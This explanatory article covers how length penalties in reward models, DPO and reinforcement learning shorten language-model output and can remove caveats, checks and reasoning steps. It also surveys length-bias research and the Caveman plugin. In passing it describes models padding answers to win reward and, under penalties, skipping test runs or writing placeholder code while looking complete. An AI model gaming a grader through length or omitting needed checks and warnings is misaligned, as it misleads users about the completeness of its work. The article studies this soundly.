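# Terseness and omitted content under length penalties

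## What length penalties are and why developers use them

A length penalty is any term in a training reward, a training loss or an evaluation score that lowers the value of a language model's output as the output gets longer. Developers use length penalties because long answers cost more, arrive more slowly and take longer to read, and because common training methods push models towards longer answers. Developers can also put a brevity instruction in the prompt, which changes what the model writes in that instance but not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Both methods can remove information the reader needs as well as padding.

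### One question, three answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant what removes mould from bathroom grout. The assistant might give any of these answers:

| Answer | Words |
|---|---|
| Great question! Mould in grout is a very common problem, and the good news is that you can deal with it at home. Household bleach is a popular choice. To use it, brush diluted bleach onto the grout, leave it for ten minutes, and then rinse it off. Open a window while you work. It is also important to note that you should never combine bleach with vinegar or an ammonia cleaner, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. I hope this helps, and let me know if you have any other questions! | 93 |
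| Brush diluted household bleach onto the grout, leave it ten minutes, then rinse. Open a window. Never combine bleach with vinegar or an ammonia cleaner: the mixture gives off toxic gas. | 31 |
| Brush diluted household bleach onto the grout, leave it ten minutes, then rinse. | 13 |

The 31-word answer cuts 62 words of filler (greeting, repetition and sign-off) from the longest one. The 13-word answer cuts another 18 words, which contained the advice about the window and the warning about toxic gas. Leaving out that advice and warning is an omission, meaning the absence of content that the task or the reader needed.

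Whether a cut counts as an omission depends on the reader. A professional cleaner already knows about bleach and ammonia and loses nothing. The person most likely to ask the question is the least likely to notice the gap, because the 13-word answer is true and seems complete. Counting words doesn't help, because a per-word penalty penalizes "I hope this helps" as much as "gives off toxic gas".

### How training came to reward length

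After a model has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers, developers usually train it on preferences. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons, so that it outputs a score R for any answer y to any prompt x. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that the first answer wins:

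$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A lead of one point means a win about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the language model. The model produces complete outputs, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Many methods sample a group of rollouts for the same prompt and score each one relative to the rest. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the final answer can replace the reward model. Models trained this way often write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer and is also part of the output. To find out whether the training helped, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers.

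Researchers had noticed by 2020 that this process made answers longer, and they mostly attributed it to a quirk of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the growth directly by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue, with machine-made labels). Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

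| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after reinforcement learning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the starting model, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

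To measure how much of the reward gain remained at equal length, the team sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained, because the trained model scored higher by writing more. More of the gain remained on Stack, perhaps because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a target such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. This reproduced most of the learned reward's improvement. Length bias in the graders cannot fully explain the result. The graders were language models standing in for humans, and the team acknowledged that such models can score longer answers higher than their content warrants. But on WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the untrained starting model averaged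 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The team guesses that a second term in the training objective, which keeps the model close to its starting point, discouraged repetitive padding, so the model added more descriptive text instead. If so, some of the added length was content, and pushing length back down could remove it.

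The bias toward longer answers seems to enter through the reward model. Always picking the longer answer would match the preference labels in only 56% to 63% of pairs, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. Deducting reward for length worked badly. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward stopped improving during training. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, and the judge preferred them to the normally trained model's answers 44% of the time. Rebalancing the Stack data so that longer answers didn't win more often worked much better. Answers fell to 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57% of comparisons with the normally trained model. Answers can therefore become both shorter and better, at least where the data offer something other than length to learn from. These models were small by today's standards, so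 the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

### Price, delay and reading time

The most direct reason to penalize length is cost, because output tokens are priced several times higher than input tokens. In 2026 OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and keeps the same five-to-one ratio for the far cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic charges $2 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) puts the typical ratio at between four and eight to one. Hidden reasoning is also billed as output, and it made up most of the billed output for GPT-5.4, one of the models in the study.

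A hundred tokens make about 75 English words, according to IT Brew's *How keeping LLM responses short can boost your AI plans*. At Astra's price, the output tokens for a million copies of the 93-word answer about grout would cost roughly $6,200, compared with $2,070 for the 31-word answer and $870 for the 13-word one. Most of the possible saving comes from cutting filler, and the last $1,200 comes from dropping the safety advice.

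Longer outputs also take more time. Microsoft calculates total response time as the time to the first token plus the time per token multiplied by the number of tokens generated. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* estimates that halving the output may cut the wait by about half, whereas halving the prompt may save only 1% to 5%, and it suggests asking the model to be "very brief". Anthropic's *Reducing latency* gives similar advice but notes that developers may need to experiment to balance output quality against token count.

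The third motive is to save readers' time. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) told the assistant to avoid redundant text because it wastes the user's time and the developer's money. The same passage lists reasons to write more: thorough answers teach the user something, and a complete email or runnable code is more useful than a fragment that someone else has to finish. OpenAI left the model to balance these reasons against the need for brevity.

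Billing changes made token use a more pressing concern in 2026. GitHub announced per-token pricing in April, IT Brew reported, and OpenAI moved its coding tool Codex to token-based billing the same month, according to Tom's Hardware. Model developers have also responded through training. OpenAI advertises Astra as trained to complete tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries.

### The Caveman plugin

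Some customers went beyond asking for shorter answers and installed tools to get them. One such tool is Caveman, a plugin for coding agents, which are programs in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Julius Brussee, a developer in the Netherlands, made it in April 2026, at first as a joke. By his count, it has since received about 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* quotes Brussee as saying that its users include developers at OpenAI, Nvidia and GitHub. Caveman is a brevity instruction, in that the agent loads rules telling the model to drop greetings, recaps and articles such as "the", and to leave code, commands and error messages unchanged.

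The Caveman documentation gives the example of a question about a web page component that keeps redrawing itself. The ordinary answer takes 63 tokens to explain that the code is likely creating a new object on every redraw, that the React library compares objects shallowly and so treats the new one as a change, and that the useMemo function would fix this. Caveman's version takes 20 tokens: "New object ref each render, so React re-renders. Wrap the prop in useMemo."

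The shortened answer keeps the fix but omits the explanation of how React compares objects, which a React programmer doesn't need but someone learning React does. It also drops the word "likely", turning a probable diagnosis into a flat statement. These omissions follow from the design. In a remark to 404 Media that IT Brew quotes, Brussee said that a lot of his tokens were going to "pleasantries, hedging, transitions, and chatty language" of no real use inside an agent's working loop. Pleasantries can certainly go, but hedging is useful when the doubt is real. In the 2024 Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, and a confident right answer above a hedged right one.

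Brussee has evidently run into this problem, because the current rules in the Caveman documentation include exceptions. The model must never drop "not", "never", "no" or "only", must keep numbers and units exact, and must return to full sentences for security warnings and irreversible actions.

The plugin saves much less money on coding agents than its advertised 65% cut in tokens suggests. For *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026), the programming-tools company JetBrains ran the agent Claude Code on 86 tasks with and without the plugin. Across the 82 tasks where both runs were clean, output fell from 592,000 tokens to 542,000, or 8.5%. An agent's output is mostly code and tool calls, which the plugin's rules exempt from shortening, so only the narration in between shrank. Task scores tied on 64 tasks, rose on 8 and fell on 10, and JetBrains concluded that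 there was no detectable loss of quality. That conclusion is fair for what JetBrains measured, but automatic tests graded the tasks, so omitting a warning from the narration could not have lowered a score.

The cuts are larger on prose answers, though a plain request for concision achieves most of them. In a run of ten developer questions that Brussee reports in the Caveman documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 6,983 tokens with no instruction, 4,334 when told to "Answer concisely." and 4,119 under Caveman. Brussee acknowledges that ten questions is a tiny sample.

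Adeyemi and colleagues tested this style of output more broadly, on eight models and five question-answering benchmarks. Terse output made three of the four commercial models 1.4 to 2.4 times cheaper to run. The mildest of their terse styles leaves out articles, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs such as "may" and "might". In that style, 52% of the answers from six of the models were correct but failed an automatic check of whether the short text and the model's normal text implied each other. An answer fails this check if it drops any substantive statement, needed or not, so the figure doesn't measure how often needed content was omitted. But it does mean that accuracy on a benchmark can stay steady while much of the rest of the answer changes.

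### Where the pressure applies and what can go missing

Developers can press on length at four points:

- In the prompt, they ask for brevity in words or through a setting such as the verbosity control that OpenAI offers on its GPT-5 models, with the values low, medium and high.
- In preference training, they change which answers win the comparisons or add a length term to the loss.
- In the reinforcement-learning reward, they deduct from a rollout's score according to its length.
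- In the evaluation score, benchmark designers correct a model's result for the length of its answers, which gives anyone who wants a high rank a reason to shorten them.

A length penalty trains a model to write a short answer that looks complete. A hard cap on tokens instead cuts off the output wherever the limit falls, often in the middle of a sentence, so the reader can usually tell that something is missing.

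What goes missing from such an answer depends on the task:

- Accuracy suffers when a model leaves out reasoning steps that it needed to solve a hard problem.
- Checks disappear when an agent skips the test run or the second look that would have exposed a mistake.
- Code comes back incomplete when the model writes a placeholder comment where a working function should be.
- Caveats and facts drop out of written answers when the model leaves out a warning, a condition or a detail that the user asked for.

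## How a penalty on length removes content

A length penalty removes an item of content when the item earns less from the grader than its length costs. Suppose the grader adds v points for an item, the item is ℓ tokens long, and the penalty charges λ points per token. The item survives training only if

$$v>\lambda\,\ell$$

Under this rule, the item's value to the reader counts only if the grader can detect it and gives points for it. The penalty will therefore remove a caveat whose value the grader can't detect, however much it matters to the person asking.

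The toxic-gas warning in the answer about grout is about 20 tokens long, so at a penalty of 0.001 points per token, including it lowers the score by 0.02 points. A grader that only checks whether the answer names something that removes mould adds no points for the warning, so any length penalty is enough to remove it. A grader that adds 0.05 points for safety information protects the warning at that penalty, but not if the developer triples it.

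Training scores whole rollouts rather than individual items. Some rollouts contain the warning and others leave it out. The ones without it score 0.02 higher, so the algorithm makes them slightly more likely, and the effect builds up over many updates. The penalty can therefore only act on content that the model sometimes omits. Items also depend on each other, since half of a two-step derivation may be worth nothing. The rule therefore predicts the direction of the pressure but not exactly which sentences will go.

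*SmartThinker* (2025), a method for shortening chains of thought, is designed to follow a similar rule, keeping steps that contribute enough to justify the tokens they use. In its tests, a strong length penalty removed useful derivation steps along with redundant self-reflection, while a weak one failed to remove the redundant steps.

### A flat charge on correct answers

In mathematics, the checking program usually gives one point for a correct final answer, and the simplest penalty takes away part of that point for each token. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as follows, where L is the length of the rollout and γ is a small charge per token:

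$$R=\begin{cases}1-\gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A reasoning step increases the expected reward here only by raising the chance of a correct final answer. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is p(1 − γL), so the step has to raise p enough to offset the penalty on the tokens it adds.

Suppose γ is 0.0001 and the model solves a problem 80% of the time in 4,000 tokens. A correct answer then earns 0.60, so the expected reward is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.480. A 500-token check that fixes a quarter of the mistakes would raise accuracy to 85% but lower the expected reward to 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.468, so training removes the check. Training would keep the same check in a 500-token answer, where it raises the expected reward from 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760 to 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. A correct answer earns less when it is longer, so an extra step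 has to raise accuracy by more to increase the expected reward.

Above 10,000 tokens, this penalty makes a correct answer score lower than a wrong one. Some problems take that long. Before training, one of the models that Peng and colleagues used averaged 12,158 tokens on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition. A developer can choose a smaller γ, but a value small enough for those problems barely reduces the padding in answers to easy ones. Some methods therefore scale the penalty to the difficulty of the problem.

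The formula penalizes length only in correct answers, although long wrong answers also waste tokens. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward for correct answers alone with one for all answers, and rewarding only correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs. When wrong answers were also rewarded for being short, a short wrong answer could score about as well as a long correct one, which made the signal to shorten correct answers less clear. According to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), an earlier method called Short-RL had shown that penalizing length only in correct answers can also make training more stable, but the reason was still unknown.

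### A charge relative to other correct rollouts

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid a fixed price per token by comparing each rollout with the correct rollouts for the same prompt:

$$R=\text{accuracy}\times\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big),\qquad z=\frac{L-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct rollouts for that problem, so z measures how long a rollout is relative to them. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α limits the fraction of the reward that a correct answer can lose because of its length. Because α is always below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

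With α = 0.4 and four correct rollouts of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens, the mean is 700 and the standard deviation is about 224:

| Length in tokens | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.34 | 0.207 | 0.917 |
| 600 | −0.45 | 0.390 | 0.844 |
| 800 | 0.45 | 0.610 | 0.756 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.793 | 0.683 |

If the group's mean and standard deviation stay fixed, a model that switches from 1,000-token answers to 400-token ones gets more reward as long as its accuracy stays above about 74% (0.683/0.917) of its former level. A model that was right 80% of the time could drop to 60% and get about the same reward.

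The mean and standard deviation change as answers shrink, however. If all four lengths halve, the mean and standard deviation halve too, so every reward stays the same. The pressure to be shorter than average therefore continues, and the penalty per token rises. Near the average length, each extra token lowers the reward by about 0.00045 points in the original group and about 0.0009 in the halved one. A step whose benefit outweighed its length penalty early in training may no longer do so later.

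Arora and Zanette prove that their length penalty doesn't reduce accuracy in an idealised setting, where the model can give any probability to any response and can produce a correct response to every prompt. The best policy then always gives the shortest correct response. A real model can't tell in advance which of its short attempts will be right, so it has to trade accuracy against length. Even in the ideal setting, the proof covers only what the checker tests, and the shortest response that ends in the right number contains no explanation for a student.

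In Arora and Zanette's experiments, accuracy fell much less than the 74% threshold would allow. With α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH, a standard set of problems, shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. Much of the removed text was evidently padding. Before training, the model wrote more than a page in response to "How much is 1+1?", and afterwards it answered within a few tokens. The threshold is the largest loss of accuracy that the reward allows, and a model with plenty of padding can shorten its answers without getting near it. At α = 0.4, accuracy fell noticeably further, which Arora and Zanette attribute to lengths dropping too quickly for the model to adapt.

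Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can make even a mild length penalty severe. Many training algorithms do this after subtracting the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. When every rollout is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales those differences to the same size however small the penalty is. In the worked example, the 400-token rollout ends up 1.32 standard deviations above the average whether α is 0.4 or 0.04. When Arora and Zanette kept the division, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so their method omits it.

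This may help explain a result from Peng and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Without a length penalty, their two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 85.1% and 87.2%, using 1,921 and 1,424 tokens. With a linear penalty, they scored 76.1% and 77.2%, using 421 and 224 tokens. Training with the penalty used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, while training without it used an algorithm that doesn't. Some of the drop in score could therefore come from the division rather than the penalty.

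Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attribute the accuracy that models lose under length penalties to the training procedure. They kept the crudest penalty, a cut-off on length, and changed the training, for example by normalising rewards over a whole batch instead of within each group. They report outputs more than 70% shorter with higher accuracy than all previous baselines. If they are right, a loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the penalty was too strong. But better training can't protect content that earns no reward, such as a caveat, which doesn't affect whether the final answer matches the correct one.

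### Taking length out of preferences

A reward model trained on preferences has to infer which features of an answer to reward. If people preferred answers with safety warnings, which also make answers longer, the model may learn to reward the warnings or just the length. Developers who want shorter answers try to remove the reward for length, but they risk removing the reward for warnings too.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected answer $y_l$, measuring both probabilities against those of a reference model, usually the model before DPO training.

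To add a length penalty, Park and colleagues replace the reward r in the usual reinforcement-learning objective with r − α|y|, where |y| is the answer's length and α is now a price per token. They solve for the best possible policy, rearrange the solution to express r in terms of that policy, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\right)$$

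Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β controls how far π can drift from π_ref. The last two terms are new, and when the preferred answer is the longer one, they make the pair look partly learned already, so the model learns less from it. With α = 0.01, a value the team used for dialogue, and answers that differ by 100 tokens, a pair starts training with a weight of 0.27 if the longer answer was preferred and 0.73 if the shorter one was. Without the length terms, both weights would be 0.5.

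The signal removed is the part of each preference that a fixed price per token could account for, whatever the tokens contained.

The team had good reason to suspect padding. In its dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as either, so the extra length can't simply reflect what people had chosen. With the length term, answers stayed much closer to their original length, and GPT-4, as judge, showed no statistically significant change in preference at the same β. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, this is fairly good evidence that the lost text added little, at least by GPT-4's judgment. The length term may have less effect when DPO runs in repeated rounds on fresh answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that Park and colleagues' term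 and a simple length penalty both reduced length only to a limited extent in that setting.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) corrects the reward model instead. It gives the model two outputs, or heads, computed from the same internal features: a quality score Q and a length score S. The model is trained so that the sum of the two scores predicts people's preferences. An extra term in the loss pushes the correlation between Q and answer length towards zero and the correlation between S and length towards one. Another term keeps the two heads from relying on the same features. Reinforcement learning then uses only Q as the reward.

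ODIN thus removes whatever part of the preferences rises and falls with length across a batch of answers. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, the correlation with length fell to about −0.03, while the share of preferences that the reward model predicted correctly fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where people had chosen the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one. Even after the correction, the reward model picked the longer answer in more than half of the pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. Length can evidently influence a choice between two answers to the same prompt even when the correlation across a batch is zero.

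Eight college students also compared answers from models trained with ODIN and models trained with an ordinary reward model. The answers were similar in average length, and the students preferred those from the ODIN models. Their guidelines listed brevity among the criteria, so their preference is weaker evidence of whether the answers were complete.

### When longer answers are better because they contain more

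People often prefer a longer answer because it tells them more, so any of these corrections that removes every correlation with length also removes credit for completeness.

A small constructed example shows how this happens. Suppose a perfect grader gives one point for a 20-token warning and nothing for 20 tokens of padding, and a dataset contains four kinds of answer in equal numbers:

| Answer | Extra tokens | Perfect grader's score | Score after removing the correlation |
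|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warning nor padding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padding only | 20 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Warning only | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Warning and padding | 40 | 1 | 0 |

The grader has no length bias, but its scores correlate with length at 0.71 because the warning both raises an answer's score and makes it longer. A flat penalty of 0.025 points per token removes that correlation. It also halves the net points an answer gains from the warning, and an answer with both the warning and the padding then scores no better than an answer with neither.

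ODIN's quality head takes the text as input, so it can do more than apply a flat length penalty. It could keep the full point for the warning and still reach zero correlation with length by penalizing padding equally, which would be a good outcome. Whether it does so depends on how well it can distinguish the warning from padding.

There is some evidence that graders reward information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used GPT-4 as a judge and varied the amount of information in answers separately from other qualities. An answer repeated three times lost to the original, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. The experiment mostly measured a model's preferences rather than people's, and it doesn't show that readers needed the added detail.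 Still, it suggests that the preference for long answers isn't only a preference for length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, so their preferences may never be independent of length.

A falling correlation between reward and length is a poor measure of success on its own. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that stronger versions of its correction ranked shorter answers higher, and presents this as a sign of reduced bias. A reward model that had stopped rewarding caveats would also rank shorter answers higher.

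*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a narrower target, that length should not affect the reward when answers are equally correct, so that a reward model never scores a wrong answer higher because of its length. Its tests use mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. The target suits mathematics, but it doesn't protect completeness elsewhere. The 13-word and 31-word answers about grout are both correct, and a grader should still prefer the one with the warning.

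### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that some questions call for longer answers than others. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's but keeps both. A third head reads the prompt and sets a weight w on the length score:

$$R(x,y)=Q(x,y)+w(x)\,S(x,y)$$

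ALBM removes the preference for length that applies equally to every prompt, but restores some of it for prompts that seem to call for a longer answer.

Bu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary reward model, ODIN and the length-balanced data that Singhal and colleagues had tried. They trained each reward model on WebGPT's general questions, then used it to train a language model whose answers initially averaged 198 tokens. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers against those of the model trained with the ordinary reward model.

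| | Ordinary | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all preference pairs | 62% | 59% | 58% | 63% |
| Errors where people chose the longer answer | 19% | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Errors where people chose the shorter answer | 64% | 37% | 39% | 47% |
| Mean answer length after training | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Wins and losses against the ordinary model | – | 25% to 45% | 28% to 31% | 37% to 28% |

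The second row is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs only by which answer had won, without considering what the question needed. Any reward model that picks the longer answer less often will make more errors in that row, even if the longer answers had won through padding.

The drop in overall accuracy under ODIN and balanced data is better evidence, as are GPT-4o's judgments. On the prompts where people had chosen the longer answer, ODIN's model won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%. On the other prompts, it won 30% and lost 22%. These results support the objection but don't settle it, because human labels and GPT-4o may share a bias towards length. Balancing the data had improved answers to Singhal and colleagues' technical questions, but here it produced the shortest answers and the worst win-loss record.

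ALBM did better than ODIN and balanced data in four further tests, on two other datasets and two other base models, but it was more accurate than the ordinary reward model in only one of them. It is also limited by design because the weight depends only on the prompt. When that weight favors a long answer, the length score rewards padding as much as it rewards a warning.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, also argue that quality shouldn't always be independent of length, since a user may ask for a particular length. Their first experiments show that reward models can depend very little on the prompt. When the team replaced each prompt with an unrelated one or a placeholder, nearly all the reward models still predicted more than 60% of people's choices, close to their normal accuracy. Always choosing the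 longer answer would have predicted 59.8%. When a prompt set a word limit, the same reward models were no better than chance at picking the answer that obeyed it.

Their response-conditioned version of the Bradley–Terry model therefore trains on preference data with added length instructions, so that the reward model learns to separate an answer's meaning from the length the user wanted. The method is meant to remove credit for unrequested length and keep credit for length that the prompt requests. The team reports improvements in preference accuracy and compliance with length instructions. This answers the objection for users who state a length. Someone who asks what removes mould from grout rarely states one, and a length instruction wouldn't help the grader recognize that the warning matters.

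### Pairs that separate content from length

The most direct response to the objection is to train on pairs of answers that differ in length or content, but not both. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to make two kinds of counterfactual, meaning answers rewritten to show what the reward would have been if one property had been different. One kind keeps an answer's meaning and changes its length, for example by adding or deleting filler. The other keeps the length and changes the content, for example by removing details.

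The team started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won, and made rewrites of each longer answer that matched the shorter one's length. If a reward model preferred the original long answer to the short one, but preferred the short one to a rewrite, its preference had flipped because of length alone. The team marked a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites produced flips, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion.

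For each biased pair, the new training data contain two corrections. One trains the reward model to prefer B to A′, and the other trains it to prefer A to A″, an answer of about the same length as A with worse content. This removes the reward for length alone and adds one for better content at the same length. It is the only method here that explicitly trains a reward model to treat an answer as worse when it loses a detail.

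The team used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model with several reward models, then compared its answers with those of the larger Llama 2 7B Chat. With an ordinary reward model, it won 28.5% of comparisons at an average answer length of 2,048. With the counterfactual data, it won 32.6% at an average length of 1,118. With ODIN, it won only 11.3% at a similar average length of 1,026. These win rates include no adjustment for length, so the improvement with the counterfactual data did not come from a bonus for shorter answers.

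The tests of the reward models themselves are less convincing. On human preference pairs where the much shorter answer had won, the ordinary reward model was right 25% of the time and the one trained on counterfactual data 49%. The second model no longer systematically chose the longer answer, but it identified the preferred answer no more often than chance. On RewardBench, a general test made of similar pairs, both models averaged close to 50%.

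The method also depends on the shortened answers keeping their original meaning, which an automatic classifier checked. If A′ has lost a caveat and the classifier misses the change, the reward model may prefer B for that reason, and the procedure will record the flip as length bias. The training data then attribute A's higher score to length rather than to the caveat, and the reward model learns to give the caveat less credit.

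## Accuracy on hard problems when reasoning is shortened

A length penalty is less likely to remove useful reasoning steps than caveats, because those steps help the model reach a correct final answer. The steps are more at risk on hard problems, where correct solutions are long and a per-token penalty takes away more of their reward. It is less clear whether models lose the most accuracy on these problems.

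Most of the evidence comes from mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K is the easiest, MATH500 (500 competition-style problems) is harder, and AIME is the hardest. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

### Why a uniform penalty weighs more on hard problems

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. A correct attempt earns 1 minus a flat penalty of 0.0001 per token, and a wrong attempt earns 0. Two attempts are correct, one with 7,000 tokens and one with 9,000, so they earn 0.3 and 0.1. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, 0.05, from each attempt's reward. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely.

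| Attempt | Advantage without a length penalty | Advantage with the flat penalty | Advantage if length is compared only among correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 7,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Correct, 9,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Each wrong attempt | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The flat penalty removes nearly all the reward for the 9,000-token solution, and the model has only one other correct attempt to learn from. On an easy problem with eight correct attempts of about 800 tokens, each would lose only 0.08 of its reward.

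Peng and colleagues attribute the damage to two faults. They call the first "dilution of the length baseline". If ρ is the share of attempts that are correct and L̄ is the average length of the correct ones, a correct attempt of length L has the advantage

$$A=(1-\rho)-\gamma\,(L-\rho\bar L)$$

A fair comparison would set a correct solution's length L against L̄, the average length of correct attempts, but the wrong attempts lower the baseline to ρL̄, where ρ is the fraction of attempts that are correct. In the example, the correct attempts average 8,000 tokens and the baseline is 2,000. The 7,000-token solution is therefore penalized for 5,000 excess tokens, even though it is shorter than the average correct attempt. If every attempt is correct, ρ is 1 and the baseline equals L̄.

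Dilution shrinks the lead that correct attempts have over wrong ones from 1 to 1 − γL̄, which is 0.2 in the example. It doesn't change how the algorithm ranks two correct attempts, because the algorithm subtracts the same average from both.

They call the second fault a "difficulty-penalty mismatch": a γ large enough to trim easy answers is too large for hard problems.

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates the advantage for correctness separately and then subtracts a length term from the correct attempts:

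$$A=A_{\text{correct}}-\beta\,\rho\,\big(\sigma(z)-\text{average of }\sigma(z)\text{ over the other correct attempts}\big)$$

σ(z) is the relative length measure that Arora and Zanette used, and β sets the overall strength. Comparing correct attempts only with each other removes the dilution. Multiplying by ρ weakens the penalty on problems that the model rarely solves. With β = 0.2, the length term in the example changes each correct attempt's advantage by only about 0.02.

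### Do hard benchmarks lose more accuracy?

Peng and colleagues used two 1.5-billion-parameter models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, and DeepScaleR, the same model after further reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, no length penalty | 85.1% (1,921) | 86.1% (4,166) | 25.0% (11,202) |
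| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, flat penalty | 76.1% (421) | 84.3% (3,069) | 23.3% (10,160) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 86.2% (3,248) | 26.5% (9,616) |
| DeepScaleR, no length penalty | 87.2% (1,424) | 89.5% (2,843) | 30.8% (7,994) |
| DeepScaleR, flat penalty | 77.2% (224) | 89.1% (2,036) | 27.5% (6,437) |
| DeepScaleR, DDCA | 86.9% (672) | 88.8% (2,082) | 29.8% (6,109) |

The flat penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest set, contrary to the argument about hard problems. But it also removed about 80% of the tokens there, compared with 9% and 19% on AIME, so the benchmarks can't be compared directly.

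DDCA saved tokens on GSM8K while keeping accuracy close to the level without a penalty. On AIME, its accuracy was higher than without a penalty for one model and slightly lower for the other. Removing the scaling by ρ lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill's AIME accuracy from 26.5% to 21.9%, while removing the separate comparison among correct attempts lowered it only to 25.4%. The scaling, which adapts to difficulty, therefore seems to matter more for accuracy than the separate comparison, which fixes the dilution. But these differences are small. In another test, which varied β, AIME accuracy ranged from 23.1% to 24.9%, so every run was below the main result.

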